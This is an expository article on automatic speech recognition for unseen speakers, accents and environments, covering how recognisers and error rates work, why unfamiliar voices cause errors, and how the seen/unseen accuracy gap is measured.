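# Speech recognition for unseen speakers and environments: why accuracy falls, how the gap is measured, and what narrows it

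## How a speech recogniser works and how its errors are counted

In automatic speech recognition (ASR), a computer converts recorded speech into text. People use it for captions, dictation and talking to phones and household devices. The system, called a speech recogniser, learns from recordings of a limited number of people in a limited number of places, and nearly everyone who later uses it is absent from those recordings. Accuracy varies widely with the speaker and the setting. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) lists rough error rates from 2023 and 2024: 1.4% of words for cleanly recorded English audiobooks, 16.2% for interviews with African American speakers, and 25.5% for dinner parties with distant microphones. People also talk more slowly and clearly when reading a book aloud than at dinner, so voices and rooms account for only part of that spread.

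### From sound to text

Suppose someone tells a voice assistant in the kitchen to "put the egg in the microwave". A word in natural conversation lasts about a quarter of a second, so these six words take about a second and a half. The microphone produces a waveform, a list of numbers that track the air pressure from instant to instant. Whisper, a recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022 and that many later systems build on, takes in 16,000 of these numbers per second, or about 24,000 for this sentence.

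A single pressure value carries almost no information about words. Whisper therefore cuts the waveform into overlapping 25-millisecond windows, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds, and measures the energy in each window across a set of frequency bands. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) used 80 bands. The bands follow the mel scale, which imitates human hearing by dividing low frequencies more finely than high ones. The system then takes the logarithm of each energy. The result is a log-mel spectrogram, a picture of the sentence with time along one axis and frequency along the other, here 150 columns of 80 numbers. Vowels and consonants leave visible shapes in it, as do the speaker's vocal tract, the room and the microphone.

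Small sliding filters then halve the number of columns to 75. These go to the encoder, the part of the model that turns sound into the numerical features used to produce text. In most current systems, the encoder is a Transformer or a close variant of one. A Transformer is a neural network in which the features at each position can draw on every other position, so the features for the vowel in "egg" depend on the sounds before and after it.

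The decoder writes the text one piece at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, given the encoder's features and the text so far:

p(y₁ … yₙ | X) = p(y₁ | X) × p(y₂ | y₁, X) × … × p(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, X)

Here X is the audio and each y is a piece of text, such as a word or part of one. Jurafsky and Martin describe the decoder as essentially a conditional language model, which predicts each piece of text from the audio and the text before it. If a running tap blurs the start of "egg", the audio may fit "leg" about as well, and the choice then depends on which word usually followed "put the" in the training text. Relying on learned word patterns usually helps, but it can also make the recogniser output words that nobody spoke. Early versions of Whisper added plausible but nearly always incorrect speaker names, because many transcripts in the training data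 named the speaker. Radford and colleagues fixed this by briefly training the model further on transcripts without speaker names.

Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) is a simpler way to get from encoder to text. For each encoder position, the model outputs either a character or a blank. A fixed rule merges repeated characters and then deletes the blanks. A blank between two identical characters stops them from merging, which preserves double letters. Without one, a run such as d-i-i-n-n-n-e-r-r collapses to "diner" even if the speaker said "dinner". Many runs can collapse to the same transcript, so the transcript's probability is the sum of their probabilities. Each character depends on the audio but not on the characters already chosen, so CTC does not learn a language model. Developers usually add a separate one and combine the two scores.

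CTC, the simpler method, is somewhat less accurate but much faster. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 systems on English recordings. In its figures for March 2026, the best system, from Cohere Labs, had a Transformer decoder and an average error rate of 5.42%. The best CTC system, from NVIDIA, came 34th with 7.40% but processed audio about five times as fast. Six of the top ten systems use a large language model, already trained on text alone, as the decoder. Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal is one of these. According to *In-Context Learning Boosts Speech Recognition via Human-like Adaptation* (Roll, Graham and colleagues, 2025), it converts audio into log-mel frames with 80 bands and passes them through an encoder. A small network then maps the encoder's features into the space where the language model represents text.

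### What the system learns from, with and without transcripts

Whisper was trained only on transcribed speech, 680,000 hours of it from the internet. For each recording, the model predicts the next piece of the transcript, and training adjusts its weights (the numbers inside the network) to make the correct piece more probable. Such pairs of sound and text teach a model how sounds correspond to spelling.

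Untranscribed audio is much easier to get than transcribed audio, and a model can learn from it too. The wav2vec 2.0 method hides stretches of a recording and trains the encoder to pick the true content of each hidden moment from a set that also includes 100 wrong candidates. To do this well, the encoder has to capture regularities of speech, such as how one sound runs into the next. The wrong candidates come from elsewhere in the same recording, so the speaker's voice and the room's acoustics are little help in ruling them out.

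This stage is called pre-training. Fine-tuning then trains the same model further on a smaller, more specific dataset, in this case speech with transcripts. In *Omnilingual ASR*, Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025) pre-trained encoders of up to about 7 billion weights on 4.3 million hours of untranscribed speech. They then built two kinds of recogniser on these encoders, one with a single output layer and CTC, the other with a Transformer decoder, and trained both on transcribed recordings.

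### Word error rate

Word error rate (WER) is the usual measure of accuracy. A scoring program lines up the recogniser's output with a correct transcript and finds the smallest number of changes that would turn one into the other. There are three kinds of change: substitutions (S), where one word stands in place of another, deletions (D), where a word is missing, and insertions (I), where there is an extra one. With N words in the correct transcript,

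WER = (S + D + I) / N

Say the kitchen assistant's output is "put the leg in microwave".

| Correct transcript | put | the | egg | in | the | microwave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | put | the | leg | in | – | microwave |
| Error | | | substitution | | deletion | |

Two errors in six words give a WER of 33.3%. The missing "the" counts as much as the error involving "leg", though only the error involving "leg" matters to the cook. Jurafsky and Martin write that researchers broadly agree that a measure giving more weight to important words would be better, but have not found one that suits every application.

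The same total can also come from different mixtures of errors. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) breaks down the results of current dictation systems, scored against a script. For Google's Gemini on English in a quiet setting, extra words came to 3.7% of the script, wrong words to 2.1% and missing words to 1.1%. In the other languages tested, wrong words were the most common error at 7.8%, while extra words came to only 0.9%.

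WER can go above 100% because it divides the number of errors by the number of words in the correct transcript, and there is no limit on how many extra words a recogniser can insert. If someone says "stop" and the output is "stop the music now", there are three insertions for one spoken word, so the WER is 300%. In *Improving Universal Access to Modern Speech Technology*, Bartelds reproduces a table by Pratap and colleagues in which a medium-sized Whisper model scores 229.3% on Amharic.

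One cause of such figures is looping, where a model repeats a word or phrase until it reaches its output limit. *asr_eval* (2026), which presents a scoring toolkit, warns that a single loop can badly distort the average on a small test set, and proposes counting any run of more than four insertions as four. When small groups of speakers are compared, one bad recording could therefore produce most of the difference. Short utterances also inflate the rate. Error rates in *HALAS* (2026), a dataset of text that recognisers invented, peak at exact multiples of 100% because many of its clips contain only a few words.

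Unless evaluators correct for formatting, "20" in place of "twenty" counts as an error. They therefore normalise the recogniser's output and the reference transcript before comparing them. They remove punctuation and capitals, drop fillers such as "um", and write numbers in one consistent way. On several datasets this step cut Whisper's WER by up to half, usually because of quirks in the reference transcripts. Radford and colleagues developed their rules by looking at Whisper's own output, and they acknowledge that the rules might favour it. Two published WERs are comparable only if both evaluations normalised the text in the same way.

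### Character error rate

Character error rate (CER) uses the same formula, with characters in place of words. In the microwave example, two edits turn "egg" into "leg" and four remove "the" and its space. Six edits over 28 characters, including spaces, give a CER of 21.4%.

Researchers prefer CER where it is hard to say what a word is. Chinese, Japanese and Thai do not put spaces between words. In some other languages, one word can express what English needs several words to say. *Language Complexity and Speech Recognition Accuracy* (2024) gives an example from Tatar that takes seven words in English, and an error in one suffix would make the whole word count as wrong under WER. Spelling can vary too. *Advocating Character Error Rate for Multilingual ASR Evaluation* (2024) compares pairs of valid written forms of the same spoken sentence, for which an ideal measure would give an error rate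 of zero. CER was usually below 10% and WER was much higher, though the sentences were chosen to bring out the contrast.

A low CER with a high WER suggests that the wrong words are close to the right ones. In French, these may be errors of gender, number or tense, according to *Qualitative Evaluation of Language Model Rescoring in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026). In *Unadapted Multilingual ASR on a Garrusi Kurdish Evaluation Set* (2026), a recogniser scored a WER of 97.85% and a CER of 51.20% on the same recordings after normalisation, which means many of the wrong words were partly right. A CER of 10% does not mean the same accuracy as a WER of 10%, so a Mandarin result in CER cannot be ranked against an English result in WER.

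### Seen and unseen

A seen speaker has recordings in the training data but is tested on different ones. An unseen speaker has no recordings in the training data. Some papers call these speakers "heard" and "unheard". The seen/unseen gap is the error rate on unseen speakers minus the error rate on seen speakers. If a recogniser has a WER of 8% on seen speakers and 13% on unseen speakers, the gap is five percentage points. If those rates later fall to 6% and 11%, transcripts improve on average for both groups, but the gap is still five points.

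Accents and environments can be seen or unseen in the same way. An accent is a pattern of pronunciation shared by people from the same region or with the same first language, and it is seen if the training data includes speakers who have it. An environment is the room, the microphone and the background noise. Roll and colleagues say that recognisers struggle with the same three mismatches, in speaker, language variety and recording conditions. These need not all occur together. For example, a new user from Glasgow might be an unseen speaker with a seen accent, in a kitchen unlike any in the training data.

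It is often impossible to tell which speakers are unseen when a recogniser was trained on data from the open internet. OpenAI has not released Whisper's training data, so outsiders cannot check whether it includes a particular podcaster. Srivastav and colleagues say they cannot fully guarantee that the models on their leaderboard were not trained on the test recordings. To make firm claims about unseen speakers, researchers need to know which speakers were in the training data, which usually means splitting the data into training and test sets themselves.

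Testing on familiar recordings can be misleading, because two recognisers with the same WER on them can perform very differently on other speech. Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on LibriSpeech, a large collection of audiobook readings. Both had a WER of 2.7% on LibriSpeech's own clean test recordings. Across thirteen other test sets, which included phone calls, meetings and accented speech, the wav2vec model averaged 29.3% and Whisper 12.8%. The two models differ in design and in how much transcribed speech they were trained on, so the comparison does not show which difference caused the gap.

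### From one user to any user

The first recognisers were each built for one person. A machine that Bell Labs built in 1952 stored ten patterns, one for each digit as its user pronounced it, and chose the pattern that best matched the incoming sound. It was right 97 to 99% of the time. Such a system is called speaker-dependent. A speaker-independent system learns from many voices and is meant for anyone. *Speech Recognition* (2013), a handbook chapter, reports that speaker-dependent systems tend to make fewer errors, but every new user needs a new system.

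Around 1990, several groups measured how many fewer errors a recogniser makes when it is trained for a single user. They used Resource Management, a US defence research task with a vocabulary of about a thousand words. Huang and Lee (1993), in *On speaker-independent, speaker-dependent, and speaker-adaptive speech recognition*, reported an error rate of 4.3% for their speaker-independent system. Systems for a single user reached 2.6% with 600 training sentences from that user and 1.4% with 2,400.

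These averages come from four test speakers, whose individual results varied. Huang's 1991 paper, *A Study on Speaker-Adaptive Speech Recognition*, reports that with 600 sentences one person's error rate fell from 5.8% to 2.3%, while another's fell only from 4.8% to 4.4%. Huang also calls the comparison unfair because the speaker-independent system had 3,990 sentences from about a hundred people, or about 40 from each. Still, a second laboratory found a similar ratio. Kubala and Schwartz, in *A New Paradigm for Speaker-Independent Training and Speaker Adaptation*, put the speaker-independent error rate in 1990 at 6 to 7%, three times that of their one-user system.

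The advantage disappeared when somebody else spoke. When Huang ran one person's model on other speakers, the error rate was 41.9%. Each user also had to record about half an hour of speech before a one-user system worked well. Developers mostly switched to speaker-independent systems, sometimes adjusting them to the individual afterwards (speaker adaptation). In the university lecture *Speaker Adaptation*, Bell (2025) still teaches that speaker-dependent systems can have much lower error rates than speaker-independent ones trained on the same amount of data. That condition is now hard to meet, because one person would have to talk day and night for about 78 years to match the 680,000 hours of audio used to train Whisper.

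## Why an unfamiliar voice or accent causes more errors

A new speaker can differ from the people in the training data in anatomy, manner of speaking, accent and dialect. Each difference causes errors in a different way, and some are much easier to correct than others.

### The length of the vocal tract

When someone speaks, the vocal folds in the larynx produce a buzz. The vocal tract, the passage from the vocal folds to the lips, strengthens some frequencies in that buzz. Speech scientists call these frequencies formants, and vowels differ mainly in the lowest two.

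For the neutral vowel in "err", the tract has nearly the same width along its whole length. It therefore behaves like a tube closed at the vocal folds and open at the lips. In such a tube, the air pressure swings most at the closed end and hardly at all at the open end. A quarter of a wavelength separates a point of greatest swing from a point of none, so the longest wave that fits is four times as long as the tube. Waves also fit when the tube holds three quarters of a wavelength, or five quarters, and so on. Frequency is speed divided by wavelength, which gives

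Fₙ = (2n − 1)c / 4L

where c is the speed of sound, L is the length of the tract and n is the number of the formant. In NCVS's *The Source-Filter Theory of Vowels*, a tutorial from the US National Center for Voice and Speech, a typical male tract is 17.5 cm long and sound travels at 350 metres per second. The formants then lie at 500, 1,500 and 2,500 Hz. A 14 cm tract puts them at 625, 1,875 and 3,125 Hz. Each formant is 25% higher although both people are saying the same vowel, so the peaks appear in different rows of the log-mel spectrogram.

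Adult vocal tracts range from about 13 to 20 cm, according to Lammert and Narayanan's *On Short-Time Estimation of Vocal Tract Length from Formant Frequencies* (2015). For these lengths, the formula gives a first formant of about 440 to 670 Hz for the neutral vowel. They cite an estimate that tract length accounts for up to 18% of the variation in formant frequencies, second only to which sound the person is saying. *Why are listeners hindered by talker variability?* points out that one person's vowel in "heed" can have the same first two formants as another person's vowel in "hid". Human listeners still identify nearly all such vowels correctly.

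A technique called frequency warping stretches or squeezes the frequency axis by roughly a single factor. This would line up any two speakers if every tract were a uniform tube, but the tongue and lips change the tube's shape from sound to sound, and tracts of different lengths can produce the same formants if their shapes differ. Lammert and Narayanan estimated tract length from the formants in short stretches of real speech from five people whose tracts measured 14.5 to 18.0 cm. Their typical (root mean square) error was about 1.3 cm, more than a third of that range.

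Children have the shortest vocal tracts, and recognisers often make more errors on their speech than on adults', though the gap varies widely. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) reports a WER of 12% for adults and 18% for children aged three to five in one set of recordings. In another, the rates were almost equal, at 14.7% and 15.0%. In a third, recorded at home with head-mounted cameras, WER was 30 to 37% for adults and 21 to 111% for children, and was highest for the youngest. In *Deep Learning Techniques for Phoneme Recognition in Italian Children's Speech* (2026), two recognisers trained on adult speech each left about 17.7% of the children's phonemes (the distinct sounds of the language) out of their transcripts.

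Speech recognizers make more errors on young children's speech partly because of children's anatomy, and partly because they pronounce and order words differently from adults. *Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children* (2025) considers physiological, cognitive and external causes separately.

### Pitch, speaking rate and voice quality

Pitch depends on how fast the vocal folds vibrate. Their vibration produces energy at multiples of that rate, called harmonics. The University of Oxford's *Resonances of Tube Models of the Vocal Tract* explains that raising the pitch moves the harmonics but not the formants. Pitch can still make a formant harder to find. At a pitch of 100 Hz, one harmonic falls on a formant at 500 Hz. At 200 Hz, the nearest harmonics are at 400 and 600 Hz, so there is no energy at the peak itself and the recogniser has to infer its position from the harmonics on either side.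 The lowest bands of the spectrogram are also narrow enough to pick out single harmonics of a high voice, which adds a pattern unrelated to the vowel.

Speaking rate changes how many columns of the spectrogram a sound fills. Whisper's encoder has one position every 20 milliseconds, so a 120-millisecond vowel fills six positions and a 60-millisecond vowel fills three. In English the vowel of "sheep" is usually longer than that of "ship", but a fast talker's "sheep" can be as short as a slow talker's "ship". Fast talkers also run sounds together or drop them.

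Voice quality can also cause errors. A breathy voice adds noise and weakens the higher harmonics, while a creaky voice produces slow, irregular pulses. Both change the numbers that the recogniser receives, usually without changing which English word the speaker means.

### Accents that shift sounds and accents that merge them

An unfamiliar accent can cause different errors depending on how its vowels differ from the ones a recogniser has learned. For example, if the recogniser learned to tell "ship" from "sheep" in one accent, another accent may shift both vowels but keep them distinct, or it may use one vowel for both words.

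In a shift, the sound of each word changes, but no two words come to sound the same. Each sound in the new accent therefore still identifies one word. The recogniser makes mistakes because it learned a different mapping from sounds to words, one suited to the old pronunciations. Enough transcribed speech in the new accent would teach it the correct mapping. *Accent Recognition with Hybrid Phonetic Features* (2021) notes that in recordings of people reading aloud, different pronunciations are all labelled with the same text. Such recordings teach a recogniser to map several sounds to one word, but only for the accents in the data.

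In a merger, "ship" and "sheep" produce the same range of sounds, so p(x | ship) = p(x | sheep). Let c be the surrounding words, and assume that they affect the sound only through the choice of word. Bayes' rule then gives

p(ship | x, c) / p(sheep | x, c) = [p(x | ship) / p(x | sheep)] × [p(ship | c) / p(sheep | c)]

The first ratio on the right is 1, so the sound doesn't help distinguish the two words and the recogniser has to rely on context. Context makes "ship" the clear choice in "the captain left the sinking ___", but it may not help at all in "I saw a ___". If a speaker says "sheep" in 60% of such sentences and "ship" in 40%, the best possible recogniser writes "sheep" every time and is wrong in 40% of them, however much training data it has.

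Some errors on merged sounds are avoidable, however. Suppose a speaker uses one vowel for both "ship" and "sheep", and it resembles the "sheep" vowel of the training accent. If that sound was fifty times more likely to come from "sheep" than from "ship" in the training accent, the recogniser will apply the same odds to this speaker, even though the sound favours neither word. It may then write "sheep" even where the context points to "ship". Training on the new accent can correct the odds, but the recogniser still won't be able to tell the two words apart by their vowel.

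Two speakers can also each pronounce "ship" and "sheep" with distinct vowels, while one speaker's "ship" sounds like the other's "sheep". No rule based on that sound alone can be right for both speakers. The recogniser can distinguish the words by taking the speaker into account, for instance by using how the same person pronounced other words in the sentence. This also resolves the overlap between vowels from vocal tracts of different lengths.

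Words that seem to merge in an accent may still differ in sound. In many varieties of English, and often in African American English, speakers drop the last consonant of a cluster, so "tent" and "tend" can both come out like "ten". Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction*, looked for traces of the missing consonant in recordings from Washington, DC and Detroit. They trained a small classifier on the encoder features for the remaining "n" to tell whether a "t" or a "d" should follow, then tested it on fully pronounced words from other speakers. At the best layer, it was right 93.5% of the time with wav2vec 2.0 features and 95% with Whisper's, compared with about 50% for guessing.

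The features retained enough information to tell the two endings apart, though some of it may have come from neighbouring words, because the encoders had processed each whole sentence. Mojarad and Tang also cite earlier work in which dropped consonants raised wav2vec 2.0's WER by a small but significant amount. The encoder can therefore contain the relevant information while the model still outputs the wrong word.

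### Dialect words and grammar

A recogniser can identify every sound correctly and still output the wrong word, because it also predicts what people are likely to say. In Scotland and parts of the United States, "the car needs washed" is ordinary grammar. Suppose the sound fits "washed" ten times better than "washing", but the training text has "needs washing" fifty times as often as "needs washed". Multiplying the two makes "washing" five times as likely as "washed", the word the person said. Both decoders and CTC systems with a language model make roughly this trade-off.

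Unfamiliar vocabulary also causes errors. In Indian English, to "prepone" a meeting is to move it earlier. A recogniser whose training data rarely or never included the word may output "postpone", which means the opposite. That mistake can then cause the decoder to get another word wrong.

Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, measured how often speech recognisers replace an unlikely word with a likelier one that sounds similar. They generated 700 sentences with a synthetic voice, each containing an unlikely word, such as "white lice" where the context suggests "white rice". Whisper large-v3 wrote the likelier word in 153 of them (21.8%). Qwen2-Audio, which uses the same Whisper encoder with a large language model as its decoder, did so in 251 (35.8%). The sentences were designed to provoke this error, so the rates do not apply to ordinary speech, but the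 comparison suggests that a stronger language model can make a recogniser more likely to replace the spoken word with the expected one.

To find where recognition errors arise, Glazer and colleagues replaced the output of individual parts of the network with what those parts produce for white noise. Changes to the encoder alone recovered the spoken word in 130 of Whisper's 153 errors. Although the decoder does the predicting, the encoder had evidently learned expectations about words as well as sounds. For a speaker of an unfamiliar dialect, some of the pull towards standard wording may therefore already be in the features that the decoder receives.

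### Habits learned from a few speakers

Training adjusts a recogniser to lower its average error on the people in the training data. With K speakers, it minimises

(loss on speaker 1 + loss on speaker 2 + … + loss on speaker K) / K

This sum does not distinguish facts about English from facts about these K people. If all of them have long vocal tracts, a rule that identifies a vowel by a formant at 500 Hz works as well as one that compares the formants with one another. The simpler rule fails only for speakers with shorter tracts. Longer recordings of the same ten people add sentences but no new vocal tracts to learn from.

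A model can also learn to predict words from the speaker's voice. In an audiobook collection, each volunteer reads particular books. If one volunteer reads only sea stories, a model that learns to favor "ship" over "sheep" for that voice will make fewer errors in training. This association doesn't help with a new speaker, and it can cause errors if the new speaker sounds like that volunteer but is talking about sheep.

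Google's engineers worried about a similar shortcut when they trained one recogniser on several national varieties of English. Older systems used a lexicon, a list of a few fixed pronunciations for each word, and it was hard to write one that suited American, Indian and Irish speakers. A network trained directly on sound and text can learn the pronunciations. But their paper, *A Streaming On-Device End-to-End Model …* (2020), warns that it may also learn to detect the accent to choose between spellings such as "color" and "colour", which would make it less robust.

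Glazer and colleagues passed partly processed features from the middle of Qwen2-Audio's encoder straight to the decoder, using 400 recordings in English, Spanish and Chinese. For 390 of the recordings, the decoder produced the sentence "Kids are talking by the door" at least once. The sentence probably comes from a set of acted recordings used to study emotion in speech. The complete model does not normally behave like this, but the experiment shows that it can fall back on memorised text when the audio gives it little information.

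### Where accent appears inside a recogniser

If a recogniser corrected fully for accent, its later layers would represent a word in the same way whatever the speaker's accent. Researchers test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the speaker's accent from the features in one layer of the frozen recogniser. A high score means that accent is easy to predict from that layer, but not that the recogniser uses this information or that the information causes errors. The probe should be tested on speakers who were not in its training data, because otherwise it may score well by recognising individual voices.

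An early study of this kind, *How Accents Confound* (Prasad and Jyothi, 2020), suggested that information about accent weakens in the deeper layers of a recogniser. It examined DeepSpeech2, a CTC recogniser trained on 960 hours of mostly American audiobook speech. Prasad and Jyothi tested the model on seven accents, using recordings with largely overlapping texts to limit the effect of differences in wording. The WER was 18.7% for Canadian speakers, 20.4% for American, 29.0% for English, 36.7% for Scottish and 49.1% for Indian.

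DeepSpeech2 has two convolutional layers, which apply small sliding filters, followed by five recurrent layers, which carry information along the sentence. Prasad and Jyothi's accent probe was most accurate on the first recurrent layer, at about 33%, compared with 14% for guessing among seven accents. Its accuracy then fell with each layer. A second probe, which identified individual speech sounds, improved in later layers but stayed much less accurate for Indian speakers than for American ones.

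In newer encoders, accent is clearest in later layers. Roll, Bhalerao and colleagues (2026), in *Categorize Early, Integrate Late*, probed 17 Transformers and seven Conformers, a variant that adds convolution to each block, using more than 50,000 utterances from seven collections. On average, accent was easiest to identify 57% of the way through the Transformers and 35% of the way through the Conformers. In Whisper large-v3, the peak came at 71%. Glazer and colleagues independently found nearly the same peak in that encoder, at layer 22 of 32, where their probe told New Zealand, Welsh Valleys, South African and Indian accents apart with 97.0% accuracy. That figure isn't comparable with the 33% from 2020, because the accents, recordings and recognisers all differ.

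Cheng, Clemmensen and Das (2026) asked in *Linguistic Distance Segregates Latent Representations in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* whether this separation goes together with errors. They used six collections of English speech and four recognisers (two sizes of Whisper, and NVIDIA's Parakeet and Canary). They looked up the distance between each speaker's first language and English on a published scale from 0 for identical languages to 100 for unrelated ones.

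Speakers with more distant first languages generally had higher error rates. After adjustment for differences between collections, the small Whisper model made roughly 50% more errors for speakers at the far end of the distance scale than for those at the near end. But distance explained only 1% to 56% of the variation between language groups, depending on the collection, the recogniser and the measure of error.

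The Fair-Speech collection showed the opposite pattern, with fewer errors for speakers whose first languages were more distant from English. All its participants lived in the United States, and many of the non-native speakers may have had little foreign accent left. When Cheng and colleagues played clips to four people, the listeners correctly told native from non-native speakers only 58.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A speaker's first language only roughly indicates how they sound, and it doesn't account for how long they have spoken English or how well they speak it.

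Cheng and colleagues then measured the distance between each non-native utterance's features and the average for native speech at every layer. In both Whisper models, this distance was greater for speakers of more distant languages, a link that became pronounced in the early-to-middle layers and persisted to the last. Utterances further from the native average also had more errors. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the recognisers preserve differences between accents instead of normalising them. Some of the separation may come from differences in microphones and rooms, because the researchers averaged the native speech across all six collections, which were recorded in different ways.

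Canary's results complicate this conclusion. Its features separated speakers by first language just as strongly, but the separation was less closely linked to errors, and its accuracy generally depended least on linguistic distance. It seems that a recogniser can encode an accent and still transcribe it well. Information about the accent can even help, as the overlapping vowels of "ship" and "sheep" suggest. A probe cannot show how this information affects transcription in a given model. Activation steering tests this more directly by changing the features and then checking the transcript.

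### How people carry an accent over to a new speaker

People also make mistakes with unfamiliar accents, but they adapt within minutes, and what they learn from one speaker can help them understand the next. Experiments have found that as few as 16 recorded sentences from one speaker can be enough, though researchers had long thought that listeners needed practice with several speakers to separate the accent from the individual.

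In *Latent speech representations learned through self-supervised learning predict listeners' generalization of adaptation*, Jin, Zhu and Jaeger proposed a simpler explanation, that practice helps to the extent that the practice speaker sounds like the new one. They reanalysed an experiment in which 320 native English listeners each transcribed 80 recordings for practice and then 16 sentences from a speaker with a Mandarin accent. Each listener's practice recordings came from five native speakers, five other non-native speakers, one other non-native speaker, or the test speaker.

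To measure how alike two people sounded, Jin and colleagues used HuBERT, a model that learns from untranscribed audio much as wav2vec 2.0 does, in a version fine-tuned for speech recognition. Each recording of a word became a path through HuBERT's feature space, with a point every 20 milliseconds. They reduced the space to three dimensions and lined up the paths of two speakers saying the same word, so that a slow and a fast pronunciation could match. The similarity of the two recordings was

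similarity = exp(−D / n)

where D is the total distance between the aligned paths and n is the number of aligned steps. Identical paths score 1, and the score falls towards 0 as they move apart. The full analysis covered 3,296 combinations of practice speakers, test speaker and word.

Listeners transcribed a word more accurately when the practice speakers' pronunciation of it was closer to the test speaker's. This held after Jin and colleagues excluded listeners who had practised with the test speaker, and after they controlled for the type of practice each group received. Features from HuBERT's last Transformer layer predicted listeners' accuracy better than features from its last convolutional layer. Listeners who had practised only with native speakers did worse than similarity alone predicted. The calculation assumes that listeners can work out how a practice speaker would have said words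 they never heard that person say.

On this account, hearing five speakers helps mainly because it raises the chance that one of them resembles the next person. The same may hold for the voices in a recogniser's training data, though Jin and colleagues tested only people. The kind of resemblance also matters, since two people can speak at the same pitch and rate but pronounce "ship" quite differently. Earlier researchers found that similarity in pitch, speaking rate and other general acoustic features did not predict how well listeners would carry over what they had learned to a new speaker.

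## How the gap between seen and unseen speakers is measured

The seen/unseen gap, as defined earlier, is an absolute gap, measured in percentage points. Dividing it by the error rate on seen speakers gives the relative gap:

relative gap = [E(unseen) − E(seen)] / E(seen)

In the earlier example, where the WER was 8% on seen speakers and 13% on unseen speakers, the absolute gap is 5 points and the relative gap is 62.5%. If more training lowers the two rates to 6% and 10%, the absolute gap narrows to 4 points while the relative gap widens to 67%. Someone who corrects transcripts by hand would notice the absolute gap, because it is the number of extra corrections per hundred words. The relative gap is more useful for comparing languages with very different error rates, but it can look alarming when errors are rare, since an increase from 1% to 2% is a relative gap of 100%.

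### Ways to divide the recordings

A dataset might contain 200 utterances from each of 20 people. In a random split, researchers shuffle all 4,000 utterances and set aside perhaps a fifth for testing. Each person then has about 160 utterances in the training data and 40 in the test data, so the test measures accuracy on seen speakers. In a speaker-disjoint split, researchers set aside all the recordings from four people, so the test measures accuracy on unseen speakers.

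When a speaker-disjoint split holds out four of 20 speakers for testing, the result depends on which four are chosen. Leave-one-speaker-out testing avoids this choice. Researchers train 20 models, each with a different speaker left out, test each model on the speaker left out of its training data, and average the results. Everyone serves as an unseen speaker once, but this requires training 20 models instead of one.

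None of these designs separates the speaker from the place. People usually record at home or at work with their own device, so removing a person from the training data also removes their room and microphone. A two-by-two test handles the two factors separately, by testing seen and unseen speakers in both seen and unseen environments. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Speech Recognition for Language-Guided Embodied Agents*, used this design for spoken instructions to a household robot. With invented error rates, the results might look like this:

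| | Seen environment | Unseen environment |
|---|---|---|
| Seen speaker | 10% | 16% |
| Unseen speaker | 14% | 25% |

A new speaker alone adds 4 points to the WER, and a new environment alone adds 6. Together they add 15 points, raising the WER to 25%, which is 5 points more than the sum of the separate effects. Researchers who had only the top left and bottom right cells would see the 15-point rise but couldn't tell how much came from the speaker, the environment, or the combination of the two.

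Public datasets do not always have different speakers in their training and test parts. VoxPopuli is a widely used collection of speeches from the European Parliament. Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* that 40% of the test speakers in its Hugging Face version also appear in the training part. UA-Speech, a collection used to study dysarthria (slurred or weak speech caused by a motor disorder), has the same 28 people in both parts. *Per-Aetiology Contrastive Severity Embeddings with Phonological Pseudo-Labelling for Multilingual Dysarthric Speech* (2026) had to remove that overlap. The overlap was small in the audiobook data for *Component-Aware Differential Privacy for Federated Multilingual Speech-LLMs* (2026), at 8 of 316 training speakers.

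Training and test data can share sentences as well as speakers. *Neyshekar* (2026) presents recordings of volunteers reading Persian sentences, often with several people reading the same sentence. In its standard split, 63.8% of the test clips contain a sentence that somebody also reads in the training data. A recogniser can learn such a sentence as text and then reproduce it for a new voice, which makes unseen speakers seem easier to recognise than they are. *Neyshekar* therefore also provides a smaller test set of 777 clips whose sentences do not occur in training.

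A large language model used as a decoder may have been trained on the text of the test sentences, even if no one speaks them in the training audio. Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed*, found the text of 6,873 of LibriSpeech's 11,126 development and test utterances in the Pile, a public dataset for training language models. They then trained language models with and without books that contain test sentences, and built recognisers on both. The recognisers assigned higher probabilities to sentences that the language model had been trained on, but WER barely changed. Including the books lowered WER on the leaked sentences from 3.94% to 3.50% in one test set and raised it from 6.85% to 6.97% in another.

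Some researchers consider repeated sentences a bigger problem than repeated speakers. *AISHELL6-whisper* (2025), which introduces a collection of whispered and normal Mandarin speech, also tests its recogniser on wTIMIT, a similar collection in English. It divides wTIMIT again so that the training and test parts have different sentences but the same speakers. It cites earlier work on whispered English in which separating the speakers reduced performance by only about 10%, and notes that separation can leave less data for training. This split is reasonable for comparing two recognisers on the same people, but it doesn't show how well either would work for a new user.

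### Unfamiliar or just difficult?

A recogniser may make more errors on new speakers for reasons other than unfamiliarity. The new speakers may mumble more, use rarer words or have worse microphones, so a recogniser trained on those same people might also make more errors. Researchers can check this by training a second model, called a matched reference model, on recordings from the test condition that are not in the test itself.

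Let E(A→B) be the error rate of a model trained on condition A and tested on condition B. The raw difference then splits into two parts:

E(A→B) − E(A→A) = [E(B→B) − E(A→A)] + [E(A→B) − E(B→B)]

The first bracket compares two models, each tested on familiar material, so it estimates how much harder B is than A. The second compares a model familiar with B to one unfamiliar with it, both on the same test, so it estimates how much unfamiliarity lowers accuracy.

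Gonzalez, Alstrøm and May (2023), in *Assessing the Generalization Gap of Learning-Based Speech Enhancement Systems*, developed this method for systems that remove noise and echo from speech. They had good reason to allow for difficulty. When they trained and tested one system, Conv-TasNet, on matching material from five different sets of databases, its improvement in a standard score of speech quality ranged from 0.57 to 1.32, although nothing in the tests was unfamiliar in kind. They expressed the second bracket as a percentage of the reference model's score and averaged it over the five sets:

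G = 100 × average of (Eᵢ − E_ref,ᵢ) / E_ref,ᵢ

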